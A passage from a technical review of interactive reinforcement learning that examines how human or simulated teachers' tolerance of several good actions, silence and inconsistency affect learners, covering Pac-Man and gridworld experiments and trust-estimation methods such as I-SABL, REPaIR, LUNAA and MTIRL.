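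For the lenient group, the learner did better by contradicting what the teachers believed they were communicating. Perhaps people naturally mean silence as approval, and an instruction can't easily change the habit. But a control experiment points to a simpler explanation. Labelling every recorded move "correct" worked significantly better than labelling every one "bad", although neither set of labels used a teacher's judgement.

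The recorded moves were better than random. The experimenters won some of their games, while a random player almost always dies on these boards. Encouraging the learner to copy the recorded moves therefore helps it, whatever a teacher thinks of those moves.

Equation 1 fits this explanation. It gives every action a starting probability of 0.5. But if, for example, 70% of the recorded moves were good, a move met with uninformative silence should have a probability of 0.7, which is what one "correct" label produces when C is 0.7. Reading silence as approval can therefore work by correcting a starting value that is too low for a competent player's moves. If the recordings had shown a beginner who was usually wrong, the same reading would have misled the learner. Cederborg and colleagues say they would need games with different balances of good and bad moves to settle the question.

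Teachers also differ in when they give no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions in which volunteers taught the animated dog to chase rats. In 93 sessions, the trainer usually gave explicit feedback after both correct and incorrect actions. In 125, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions but stayed silent after mistakes. In 6, the trainer usually punished mistakes but stayed silent after correct actions, and in the other 3 the trainer was mostly silent after both.

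Silence therefore indicated a mistake in the largest group of sessions, the opposite of the interpretation that worked in Pac-Man. This was probably partly because Loftin and colleagues had recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where many trainers rely on rewards. Among paid online workers who trained the same dog, 151 of 178 sessions had explicit feedback after both correct and incorrect actions, and only 25 relied mainly on rewards.

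Their model of the trainer makes the meaning of silence precise. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ+ after an action she considers correct, and with probability μ− after one she considers wrong. This gives:

P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

For a trainer who relies on rewards, μ+ might be 0.1 and μ− 0.9. If ε is 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one, so silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about 4.6. If a recorded Pac-Man move had a 0.7 probability of being correct, silence would lower it to about 0.34. But if the learner believes that the trainer gives feedback only to punish, it multiplies the odds by 4.6 and becomes more confident in a mistake each time she stays silent about it. If μ+ and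 μ− are equal, silence carries no information and the learner should ignore it.

Loftin and colleagues designed an algorithm, I-SABL, that infers the trainer's habits during training. Once explicit labels have identified the correct action in some situations, the learner compares how often silence followed correct and incorrect actions there and uses the result to interpret silence elsewhere. In a study in which 26 people completed at least one session, I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in half of its sessions, significantly more often than a version that treated silence as uninformative.

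Like SABL, I-SABL assumes one correct action per situation. If two actions are good, it must count one as wrong, and can then misinterpret a silence that meant "fine" as the trainer's usual response to errors. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that some teachers may be silent about moves that are acceptable but perhaps not optimal, and others about moves that are bad but not disastrous.

### Ten volunteers and one preferred action at a time

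*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports a second case in which people taught better than an oracle. Ten volunteers taught the learner as it trained on the small Pac-Man grid that Griffith and colleagues used and on Cart-Pole, in which the learner moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

The experimenters compared four ways of using the teacher's input. Three were the alternatives to Advise: Action Biasing, Control Sharing and Reward Shaping. The fourth, Q Augmentation, adds the teacher's signal to the learner's Q-values. The experimenters also built an adaptive algorithm that picked one of the four for each game, increasingly picking those that had earned more reward.

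In all of these methods, the teacher's input was a reward vector, a list with one number for each action. The action the teacher considered best received a positive number, and every other action received the negative of that number. Suppose the teacher prefers "up" and the number is 10. If the game's own rewards are 10 for "up", −500 for "down" and 0 for "left" and "right", Reward Shaping changes them to 20, −510, −10 and −10. "Left" loses 10 points even if it is as good a move as "up".

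Every teacher in this study, human or oracle, could mark only one move as good at a time. A teacher who accepted two moves could show this only by preferring different ones on different visits to the same state. If the learner adds the feedback vectors together, a teacher who prefers "up" once and "left" once leaves both at 0 and the other two actions at −20. After two visits, an oracle whose stored policy goes "up" would have put "up" at 20 and the other three actions, including "left", at −20.

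Each training run took between an hour and an hour and a half, for 30,000 games of Pac-Man or 2,000 of Cart-Pole. After some practice, each volunteer completed five runs, for a total of 50. To keep the work bearable, the experimenters set the target for human input at 1% of steps and showed the volunteers how much they had given so far. Volunteers could press a key to slow the game before giving advice. They gave most of their advice early in training, which worked better than giving it late or spreading it out.

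With human teachers in Pac-Man, the adaptive algorithm did best, and Action Biasing and Control Sharing generally did better than the other two methods. In Cart-Pole, the four methods did only slightly better than Q-learning without a teacher. The experimenters attribute this to the difficulty of judging a continuously moving pole.

The reported comparison between people and the oracle covers only Pac-Man. The learner performed better with people, but the evidence is a set of learning curves with no table of scores or significance test, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The 50 human runs again came from far fewer than 50 people.

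The experimenters explain the result in nearly the same words as Cederborg and colleagues, saying that a human might approve several good strategies while the oracle had only one. They add that a person might, for example, occasionally move toward the ghost to get food sooner, which the oracle seldom recommended.

The shortcut and the longer route may not be equally good moves. A safe shortcut is better, because each step loses a point, but a risky one may be worse. The experiment also used a discount factor of 0.7 for Pac-Man, which reduces the value of a 500-point prize ten moves away to about 14 points. If the oracle's policy came from Q-learning with the same discount factor, it was not designed to maximise the cumulative reward by which the experimenters judged the learners. People who played to win could have given better advice for that reason alone.

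The timing of the advice also differed. To match the early-advice strategy, the experimenters had the oracle teach during an initial share of the games, which at the 1% setting would be the first 300 of 30,000. The volunteers could choose when to give advice, and might have saved it for the moves that mattered most.

*Interactive RL via Online Human Demonstrations* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), by largely the same team, describes what appears to be the same experiment. There, people choose an action for the current state instead of judging the learner's action. This fits the reward vector, but it makes "approving several strategies" a less accurate description of what the volunteers did.

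Yu and colleagues again report that the oracle did worse, but no longer mention that it didn't account for other winning policies. They suggest instead that people pursue outcomes such as exploration, novelty or near-danger, which aren't always directly related to task performance. They don't test this explanation either, and it isn't obvious why such goals would raise the learner's score, unless the extra exploration happened to be useful.

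### Whether tolerance caused the difference

In both experiments, the researchers looked for an explanation after people had unexpectedly beaten the oracle. Neither team varied the teacher's tolerance while keeping everything else the same. In their abstract, Cederborg and colleagues say only that the result "might be because humans do not discourage exploring multiple winning policies". In their conclusion, they say more firmly that people did better because they could recognise many ways of winning. Sahni and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers from the 2015 study, later wrote that the 2015 set-up was not designed to verify this.

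The explanation has direct support, because the oracle did reject winning moves, and under Equation 1 such rejections make a learner less likely to play well. But nobody has measured how much of the 18-point gap on board 2 or the 41-point gap on board 3 came from those rejections.

Some of the people's advantage may have come from how often each teacher gave feedback. If the oracle was silent about many more moves than the people were, its labels would have helped less even if they were all correct. Because all the teachers judged the same moves, Cederborg and colleagues could have checked this without new volunteers by deleting the people's labels wherever the oracle had none and running the learner again. If the people's advantage had disappeared, the amount of feedback would have been a better explanation than the people's tolerance of different moves.

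People may also have done well just by being generous with positive feedback. In the control experiment, labelling every recorded move "correct" worked better than labelling every one "bad". A volunteer who pressed "correct" after almost every move would therefore have looked tolerant and taught the learner something, without recognising any alternative strategy. This possibility is realistic, since about 70% of the rewards in the cake-baking study by Thomaz and colleagues were positive. Cederborg and colleagues do not report a score for the all-"correct" labels alongside the people's scores, so we can't tell from their results how much the volunteers' judgement added beyond what labelling every move "correct" would have achieved.

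The shared value of C is a smaller concern. A single-policy oracle judges bad moves more reliably than good ones, as in the nine-cell grid. With C at 0.7, the learner therefore gives too little weight to the oracle's negative feedback on real mistakes and too much to its negative feedback on good alternatives. The experiment used only one value of C, and a different one might have narrowed or widened the gap between the oracle and people.

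An oracle that approved every optimal move and rejected all others would separate the effect of accepting several optimal moves from the effect of approving suboptimal ones. The experimenters could make it give feedback exactly as often as a single-policy oracle. Sahni and colleagues later built such teachers for gridworlds, partly because they thought the results might also be explained by people steering the learner toward policies that are easier to learn.

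## Gridworld tests of approving every optimal route or only one

In the Pac-Man experiments, people taught better than a computed expert, but the results could not separate the effect of a teacher's tolerance from the effect of how often the teacher gave feedback. Sahni and colleagues replaced the people with programs and Pac-Man with gridworlds simple enough that they could compute every optimal policy. Their programmed teachers never approve a bad move and differ mainly in which good moves they approve.

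The two smallest worlds each have two routes from the start to the goal. In the blocks world, the routes are equivalent, and walls close off everything else. In the pits world, pits line one of the routes. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, falling into a pit gives −10, and either ends the episode. Moves always go where the learner intends, so a learner that knows the way can walk past the pits safely, and both routes are optimal.

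### What ten students preferred

Before testing the programs in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students who knew nothing about the project to judge a learner's moves as positive or negative. All the students saw the learner follow the same prepared policies in both worlds. The experimenters then interviewed them about which route they had favoured.

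In the pits world, six students preferred the safe route, most often because it was "less dangerous", and four had no preference. In the blocks world, nobody had a preference, because the routes looked identical.

The six were allowing for a learner that might still make mistakes. They were not correcting an error, since the reward gives both routes the same value. The four without a preference did not all have the same reason. One wanted the learner "to know more than one path", which is a reason to approve both. Another based feedback on the learner's first action, which is closer to following the learner's choice.

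Ten people are too few to establish how common each preference is. If six out of ten prefer the safe route, the share among similar students could be from about 26% to 88%. The answers are also self-reported. Sahni and colleagues don't report how the students labelled the first step toward the pits, so we don't know how many of the six rejected it and how many approved it less enthusiastically.

### The simulated teachers

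The longer of the two 2016 papers defines four kinds of teacher:

| Teacher | Approves | Rejects | Gives no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-policy | Any optimal action | Any other action | – |
| Single-policy | The one action its policy takes in that state | Any other action, even an optimal one | – |
| Single-path | The one action that continues its route | Any other action in a state on the route | In all states off the route |
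| Adaptive | Optimal actions, with a probability that depends on the learner's past choices | Any action that is not optimal | – |

A teacher that has a judgement gives it with probability L = 0.3, so it is silent after at least 70% of moves.

The adaptive teacher follows this rule:

P(approve a in s) = exp(n(s, a) − n(s, a_max)) if a is optimal, and 0 if it is not.

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a_max) is the highest such count among the optimal actions. All the counts start at zero, so at first the teacher approves every optimal action, just as the all-policy teacher does. Suppose "right" and "down" are both optimal in a state, and the learner has gone right five times and down three times there. The teacher still always approves "right", but approves "down" with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.14. If "right" leads by five, that probability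 is below 1%. Sahni and colleagues don't specify whether the teacher rejects "down" the rest of the time or stays silent.

The adaptive teacher deliberately turns a small lead into a strong preference by always approving the optimal action the learner has practised most. In Advise, the learner's arithmetic has the same effect, whatever the teacher wants. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people also adjust their feedback to the learner's current policy. But people don't necessarily follow the adaptive teacher's rule, since a trainer who wants the learner to improve may stop praising what it already does.

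In the pits world, the single-policy and single-path teachers each have a safe and a risky version. At the start, the safe-policy teacher approves the step toward the safe route and rejects the step toward the pits. If the learner goes toward the pits, this teacher still labels its moves there correctly, while the safe-path teacher gives no feedback on the route toward the pits. The risky versions do the same with the routes swapped.

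In this world, only the starting cell has two optimal actions. The all-policy and risky-policy teachers therefore disagree only about the first step toward the safe route, which the all-policy teacher approves and the risky-policy teacher rejects.

### What the learner believes about its teacher

Like the learner in the experiment by Cederborg and colleagues, this one combines Q-learning with the evidence from feedback. Instead of a single consistency, C, it has a table with separate probabilities for optimal and non-optimal actions:

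| | "Good" | "Bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Action is optimal | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Action is not optimal | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The table holds the learner's fixed beliefs and does not affect the feedback. The learner believes that its teacher rejects 30% of the optimal actions it judges, but the all-policy teacher never rejects an optimal action.

The second row adds up to only 0.8. This seems more likely to be a misprint (perhaps 0.6 should be 0.8, or 0.2 should be 0.4) than a 0.2 probability of silence. The first row adds up to 1, so silence would have zero probability after an optimal action. A learner using those probabilities would conclude from one silence that an action could not be optimal, yet these teachers are silent most of the time. The experiments may also have used the numbers as printed, because Bayes' rule needs only the ratio between the two rows.

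With the printed numbers, each "good" multiplies the odds that an action is optimal by 3.5, and each "bad" halves them. If the 0.6 should be 0.8, each "bad" instead divides the odds by about 2.7. If the 0.2 should be 0.4, each "good" multiplies them by 1.75. The comparison between teachers is still fair because all the teachers taught the same learner, but the size of the differences may depend on which numbers the experimenters used.

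Sahni and colleagues don't print the formula that uses the table, which is a more serious gap. With Equation 2, the learner would drift toward one of two good actions even if its teacher approved both. They describe the all-policy teacher as encouraging the learner along every optimal route, which fits Equation 1 better.

### One fork, with pits along one branch

In the small blocks world, all the teachers did almost equally well, but their results differed more in the pits world. The experimenters ran 1,000 independent trials with each teacher and averaged the reward in each episode. The learners with the safe-path and safe-policy teachers reached optimal reward first, as expected.

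Surprisingly, both risky teachers also beat the all-policy teacher. Average reward was statistically significantly below the optimum until episode 109 with the risky-policy teacher and until episode 177 with the all-policy teacher. More trials would probably have made both episodes later, because the test could then have detected smaller shortfalls. Still, the gap is large for two teachers that disagree about one action in one cell.

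The all-policy teacher ranked behind both the safe-policy and risky-policy teachers, and the danger of the pits can't explain this. A learner whose teacher approves both routes has no reason to spend more than about half its episodes beside the pits, while the risky-policy teacher steers its learner there from the start. If only falls mattered, the all-policy teacher would have ranked between the other two.

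Sahni and colleagues' explanation is that the risky-policy teacher greatly reduces how much of the world the learner explores. Suppose, for example, that a learner has to walk a route 50 times before it stops making mistakes on it. If the teacher gets it to take the same route in 90% of episodes, it masters that route after about 56 episodes. If the learner instead splits its episodes evenly between two routes, it keeps making mistakes on both until about episode 100. It needs only one of them, because it always starts in the same cell and its moves always take it where it intends.

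In this world, the adaptive teacher did better than the all-policy teacher but worse than the safe teachers. This fits the same explanation, because the adaptive teacher lets the learner try both routes and then approves only one, but has no way of favouring the safe route.

The learner had nearly identical learning curves with the safe-path and safe-policy teachers. It soon took the safe route almost every time, so how each teacher would have judged the other route made little difference.

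### Fifty-seven forks

The experimenters then built larger versions of both worlds on 10-by-10 grids. In each, 57 states have two optimal actions, which gives 2⁵⁷ optimal policies, or about 144 quadrillion. For the single-policy and single-path teachers, they picked a policy or route at random from all the possible ones.

Some of these optimal policies are easier to learn than others. Suppose the goal is below and to the right. In an open cell, moving up or left takes the learner further away. In a cell against the left-hand wall, only moving up does, because moving left leaves the learner where it is. A learner that often moves at random is therefore less likely to move away from the goal along a wall. This effect was known for ordinary Q-learning in the 1990s, and it means that a teacher can help or hinder the learner by its choice among equally good routes.

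With so many routes, a single-path teacher can rarely give feedback early on. If its route includes ten choices between two equally good moves and the learner picks at random each time, the learner follows the whole route once in 1,024 attempts on average. In the larger pits world, the safe-policy teacher, which can judge moves anywhere, now did significantly better than the safe-path teacher.

Even so, the safe-path teacher beat both the all-policy and the adaptive teacher. Its feedback covered only a small part of the grid, but it drew the learner away from the pits, while the all-policy teacher encouraged the learner in both directions. Because the safe-path teacher both steered the learner away from danger and reduced exploration, the result doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

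The order changed in the larger blocks world, which has no pits and so no serious mistakes to avoid. The single-path teacher's learner was the slowest to reach the goal by a shortest route, and the all-policy teacher's learner did slightly better than the others, so more complete feedback at least did no harm. An enlarged part of the learning curves shows this slight lead, but Sahni and colleagues report a significance test only for the slowness of the single-path teacher's learner.

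### Random starting positions

In all these tests the learner started from the same place. The experimenters then changed the larger pits world so that each episode began in a random empty cell. The all-policy and adaptive teachers did best in this version, and their learners earned significantly more total reward over the learning period than those of the safe-policy or risky-policy teacher. The risky-policy teacher started worse than the safe-policy teacher but overtook it at around episode 15.

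Sahni and colleagues explain both results by what the learner practises. A learner that may start beside a pit has to know how to leave. The safe-policy teacher steers the learner away from the dangerous area whenever it can, so the learner gets little practice there. With the risky-policy teacher, the learner falls often at first, then learns to avoid falling. The all-policy teacher lets the learner practise everywhere.

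This is plausible, but a second mechanism could contribute. A single-policy teacher approves an action in every cell, so its advice is complete wherever the learner starts, but it rejects the second good action where there is one. Suppose the learner arrives in an unfamiliar cell where two of the four actions are optimal, and tries one at random. With the printed table and Equation 1, one label from the all-policy teacher raises the learner's chance of a good move on the next visit from 50% to about 55%, on average. One label from a single-policy teacher raises it to less than 53%, because a quarter of the time the teacher rejects a good move. These early gains matter more when every episode can begin somewhere unfamiliar. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from the benefit of practice.

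The experimenters also ran tests in which each action the learner chose had a 0.1 probability of being replaced by a random one. In the larger blocks world, the teachers ranked in the same order as before, although the learner with the single-path teacher became even slower.

They don't report the same test with pits, where it would have changed the problem. With four actions, a learner walking beside a pit would have about a 2.5% chance of falling in at each step, or about 22% over ten steps. Its average reward would drop from 10 to roughly 5.5, before discounting. The two routes would no longer tie, and the six students who preferred the safe one would have picked the optimal route.

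### When to teach one route and when to teach many

Tolerant teaching was not always better in these tests. In the pits world, a teacher that rejected an optimal first step taught faster than the all-policy teacher, which made no errors. Accurate feedback about which actions are optimal can still give the learner more to learn than the task requires. But the single-route teachers' advantage depended on the learner staying in familiar states, and it disappeared when the learner started from random positions.

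Other work suggests the same trade-off with different kinds of teaching. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) trained 100 simulated robots to clean a table and considered each as a possible adviser for new learners. The robots can complete the task by a shorter or a longer path. A robot that specialised in the shorter path received an average reward of 0.11 per episode in training, while a generalist that had practised both received about −0.004. The generalist was still the better adviser, and its learners received more reward and improved faster.

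The specialist had never visited some of the states. Its values there were still the random numbers it started with, so any advice it gave in them would have been arbitrary. This supports covering more states, but it isn't a case of tolerance, because the advisers recommended one action at a time and the two paths were not equally good.

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied which states to label with rewards when only some can be labelled. The learner used recorded moves, so the choice of labels could not affect what it explored. In a cliff-walking task with 30% of the states labelled, the average return was −93 when the states were chosen by following the routes of the learner's current policy, and −1,275 when they were chosen at random. In a world of two connected rooms, where the best possible return is 1, random choice did better, averaging 0.5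 while the methods that followed routes averaged 0.1.

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that concentrating feedback on a route works when good routes are few and narrow, and that spreading it widely works when there are several. They also note that the two-room world has a bottleneck, a passage that the recorded moves seldom visit and that random choice is more likely to label, so the number of good routes may not fully explain the difference. Still, their result shows that concentrating feedback on a route can help even when the feedback doesn't influence exploration.

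The gridworlds support two explanations of the Pac-Man result. One is that people beat the oracle because they accepted several routes. The ghost turns at random, so Pac-Man can't keep to one rehearsed route, which resembles the random starts under which the all-policy teacher did best. The other is that people favoured an easy route, which could be enough to beat an oracle with an arbitrary winning policy even if they weren't especially tolerant. The safe teachers did best when the start was fixed, and six of the ten students said they preferred the safe route.

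Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their conclusions extend to large or continuous worlds. A learner that stores a separate value for every cell can't apply what it learns in one cell to another. A neural network can, which might make a single route easier to teach but could also spread the rejection of a good action to similar states where that action is also good.

Unlike people, the teachers also never gave the wrong feedback by mistake. They never approved a move that was acceptable but not optimal, so the experiments don't test the leniency that let the learner in the corridor pace back and forth forever. None of the ten students trained a learner whose progress the experimenters measured.

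The experimenters could build the all-policy teacher for 2⁵⁷ policies because the grids were symmetrical and simple. In most tasks nobody can identify every optimal action, so researchers make a critic from one set of recommended actions, as *Newtonian Action Advice* did two years later.

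## How a tolerant teacher comes to be scored as unreliable

Researchers can also grade a human teacher by counting how often her labels match a set of recommended actions. Advise needs a number like this because someone has to supply the teacher's consistency, C. But if several actions are good and the set includes only one of them, her approval of the others counts as a mistake.

### Agreement with one reference policy

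A short calculation, which doesn't come from any of the papers, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a state has n actions. A flawless teacher accepts k of them and labels all n equally often, while the reference policy allows only one of her k. She and the reference agree on the action they both approve and on the n − k actions they both reject. They disagree on the remaining k − 1, so:

agreement = 1 − (k − 1)/n

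The table applies this to four actions and shows what Advise would do if someone used the result as C. The last column gives the probability that Equation 2 assigns to the right action in a different state, where only one action is right and the teacher has correctly labelled each action once.

| Actions she accepts | Agreement, used as C | Effect of one "right" on an action's odds | Probability of the only right action elsewhere |
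|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Close to proof | Almost 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Multiplies them by 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | None | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Divides them by 3 | 0.04 |

A teacher who accepts two actions looks careless, one who accepts three seems to be guessing, and one who accepts all four seems to have swapped the two keys. Misjudging her does no harm in states where every action is acceptable, but it is harmful where only one is safe. Although her labels there are accurate, Advise uses the same C in every state and would choose the safe move only 4% of the time.

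If the number of acceptable actions varies between states, the formula uses the average. In the nine-cell grid the average is 1.5, which gives 0.875. This is the same 87.5% as before, but the single policy is now the standard, so the tolerant teacher appears to make the mistakes.

The teacher's score also depends on what the learner does. Once the learner has stopped making mistakes and takes each of the k accepted actions equally often, her score falls to 1/k. With two accepted actions she scores 0.5, so she seems to get worse as the learner improves. If the learner instead follows the reference policy, she scores 1.

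Part of the problem is that Advise uses one number, C, for both kinds of label. A teacher who accepts three actions out of four has C = 0.5, so Advise gives her labels no weight, even though any action she labels "wrong" is certainly bad. A learner with separate probabilities for approval of the reference action and approval of any other action, like the one in the gridworlds, could use her "wrong" labels. It would also treat approval from a teacher who accepts everything as uninformative, rather than as evidence against the action.

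### Checking labels against reward

Some learners estimate for themselves how much to trust a teacher, and a tolerant teacher's score depends on what they compare her advice with. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) describes two methods, by Sridharan (2011) and Lin and colleagues (2017), that check whether the teacher agrees with what the learner has worked out from reward. If such a method compares only the preferred actions, a teacher who recommends "right" loses trust once the learner has settled on "up", even when the two are equally good. She loses no trust over such a tie if the method compares Q-values instead.

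*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) presents REPaIR, a method that instead judges each label by the reward that followed. For each combination of state, action and label, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any episode in which that combination occurred. It rescales these records so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Trust in a "right" label equals the rescaled record, and trust in a "wrong" label equals 1 minus it. REPaIR keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

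Suppose one teacher in the nine-cell grid approves "up" and rejects "right" in the start cell, and another does the opposite. Both moves can lead to the best return. Once the learner has seen that they can, it gives full trust to both approvals and none to both rejections, so REPaIR turns the rejections into approvals. This doesn't change its trust in either teacher's labels in other states, because it assigns trust to each label in a particular state, not to each teacher. This follows from the formula, but the experiments had no such pair of teachers.

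In the main experiment, the learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, and it could do this in 15 different orders, all equally short. When giving "perfect" feedback, the simulated critic approved adding an object to any bin that still needed one, so it accepted all 15 orders. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues then made the feedback wrong in a randomly chosen share of the states.

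They compared policy shaping with REPaIR, using C = 0.8 throughout, against policy shaping alone with ten different values of C. When feedback was correct in 40% of states, REPaIR did significantly better than all ten. When feedback was perfect, it did better than six and worse than three. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because five of the ten values were below 0.5, which made the learner treat approval as criticism. In a small physical robot trial with five runs per method, REPaIR had the highest average score, but the differences were not significant.

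Using the best reward ever seen also protects some moves that aren't good. In the bin task, the fastest solution earns 94, but a learner that adds one object too many and takes it out again can still earn 92. Suppose the lowest record is −10, from ending the task immediately. The extra move then has a rescaled record of 0.98, and a correct "wrong" for it has a trust of only 0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.05 that the experimenters used for policy shaping, so REPaIR would turn the correct criticism into approval. The method therefore protects a tolerant teacher's feedback but can reverse that of a teacher who objects to wasted moves.

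Wei and colleagues' method, Deep Policy Shaping, trains a neural network on the labels so that the learner can apply feedback from one state to similar states. The network gives each action its own probability of being optimal, so two actions in the same state can both have high probabilities. The experimenter sets the trust parameter, C, by hand, so the method doesn't estimate it.

The experimenters tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach a target. The oracle approved any action with a Q-value within 2.5% of the best. The experimenters then reversed a known share of its labels and gave the learner the true value of C. Averaged over 100 random settings of the other parameters, the method beat a learner without feedback by 16% when all labels were correct and by 4% when 75% were correct. When 60% were correct, it did about 2% worse. Only the 16% gain was significant.

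If two teachers gave opposite labels to an action equally often, the training objective would push its probability to 0.5, as if nobody had labelled it. The learner would lose information about that action, but neither teacher would be scored as less reliable, because C is fixed. If an experimenter obtained C by comparing teachers with a single expert policy, a tolerant teacher would again be scored as unreliable.

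### Advice that alternates between two good moves

A learner can also check a teacher against her own past advice. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called LUNAA, in which the teacher recommends an action instead of judging one. For each state, LUNAA stores up to ten recent recommendations and calculates:

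consistency of an action = (share of recommendations for that action − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0 if the result is negative

An adviser who always recommends "up" scores 1 for consistency. If she recommends "up" five times and "right" five times, both moves score 0, and so would the moves of an adviser who chose evenly among three bad ones. LUNAA also has a reward-based score, adapted from REPaIR, that could rate "up" and "right" equally highly. But overall trust is the lowest of the separate scores, so a high reward score can't make up for a zero for consistency. The learner would reject either recommendation and fall back on its own policy.

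The consistency score does help with the problem it was designed for. In a simulated gridworld, the adviser was right in every state but one. When it picked its advice in that state at random from the bad moves, a learner using consistency and reward learned significantly faster than one that relied more on its own policy over time. When the adviser always gave the same bad advice, there was no clear advantage. The simulation didn't include an adviser who alternates between two good moves, so that adviser's score of zero comes from the formula alone.

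A simple fix would be to apply the consistency check only if the recommended actions have led to clearly different returns. But the learner can't know this at the start, when advice is most useful.

### Trainers who grade one another

With several teachers, a learner can compare each of them with the group. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) does this for tasks where reward is too rare to check the teachers against. Each teacher gives a positive label if she thinks the action was the best one and a negative label otherwise. The system combines the labels into a verdict, giving more weight to more trusted teachers, and uses the verdict as the learner's reward. Teachers who agreed with the verdict then gain trust and the others lose it. Trust changes more when the verdict is more certain.

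Guo and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 questions with two possible answers, using 50 simulated trainers who each had a 10% chance of answering any given question. The combined method was nearly always more accurate than majority voting, especially when some trainers were much better than others. Majority voting did slightly better when all the trainers were equally accurate and right less than 75% of the time. Of 900 statistical comparisons between the method and its alternatives, 487 were significant.

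In a second test, five simulated trainers taught a learner to cross a gridworld with cliffs. When the trainers' average accuracy was 70%, the learner came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for a learner with one trainer. The correct labels came from a single table of Q-values, so the trainers made mistakes at different rates but all favoured the same policy.

The trust formula shows what could happen if they did. Suppose four trainers follow the same policy and a fifth approves both optimal actions in states with four actions. If all five label every action equally often, the fifth agrees with the verdict three times out of four. Her trust settles near 0.75, the figure in the table above, while the others' trust approaches 1. If she correctly approved all four actions in most states, her trust would fall toward 0.25, and the system would start treating her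 approval as evidence that an action was bad.

Trainers who each insist on one policy can fare worse. Suppose "up" and "right" are both optimal in a cell, but three trainers approve only "up" and two approve only "right". Everyone starts with a trust of 0.5. After ten labels on these two moves, each of the three has a trust of about 0.89 and each of the two has about 0.11. The two would regain trust from labels in states where all five agree, so the damage depends on how often moves tie for optimal.

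Majority voting would also reject the minority's move, but it keeps no record of who lost the vote, so the minority's labels would keep their full weight in other states. Unfortunately, so would a careless trainer's. To reduce the weight of careless trainers only, a system would have to know whether an outvoted trainer was wrong or had chosen another acceptable move. The same difficulty can arise when text annotators disagree.

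### Slips, delays and changing standards

Real teachers also vary for reasons unrelated to tolerance. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how often people contradict themselves. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button, without mentioning that the second hundred repeated the first. Half the workers labelled each clip good or bad, and the others rated it from 0 to 10.

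Workers who used two labels gave the same label both times for 76.3% of the clips. Those who gave ratings repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points 77.7% of the time. If every contradiction in the two-label group were an independent slip by someone with a fixed opinion, 76.3% self-agreement would correspond to a C of about 0.86. This estimate is rough because opinions also changed. For 15 of the 45 workers who used two labels, the overall pattern of feedback changed significantly between the two halves.

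Repeating a clip can therefore help distinguish tolerance from carelessness. A tolerant teacher who approves both "up" and "right" will approve each of them again, even if her agreement with a reference policy is 0.75, whereas a careless teacher contradicts herself. The test works when the teacher judges a given action, but not when she recommends one, because a teacher who is happy with either move may well recommend a different one the second time.

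The workers also differed from one another. On average, a worker in the two-label group had a significantly different feedback pattern from 58% of the others. But the test compared workers' overall mix of good and bad labels, not their labels for particular clips. Two workers could differ only because one was more generous, even if they would have ranked the clips in the same order.

Yu, Aronson and colleagues correct some of this variation in ratings with a filter, STEADY, that sorts a person's ratings into a higher and a lower group and rescales them accordingly. Learners trained on the filtered ratings earned on average 4.22 more reward, on a scale from −50 to 14, than learners trained on good-or-bad labels. The filter can adjust for a generous rater, but it cannot determine whether she approved two actions because both were good.

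Delayed feedback causes a different kind of error, making a careful teacher look erratic. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a typical lag of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and a person's feedback. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made another 6 to 24 decisions by the time a label arrived. A learner that applied the label to the latest action would often credit the wrong one. MacGlashan and colleagues instead assign the label to an earlier action and spread some of its effect over the actions before that. Shifting labels back in time should improve a teacher's agreement with a reference policy if delay caused the disagreement, but not if tolerance did.

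A teacher may also judge the same behaviour differently because the learner has changed. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain cells. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

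Each worker saw three episodes and moved a slider after every step, from −50 for the harshest punishment to 50 for the greatest reward. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour. The experimenters compared the feedback on the first step of the third episode, when every worker saw the same action in the same state.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
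|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which showed no significant difference from each other. An estimator that judged these workers against the shortest route would mark down those who rewarded an improvement that was still a detour, although they were responding sensibly to progress.

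MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where both values assume that the learner keeps its current policy.

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the learner usually does. The COACH algorithm uses the teacher's feedback as an estimate of the advantage.

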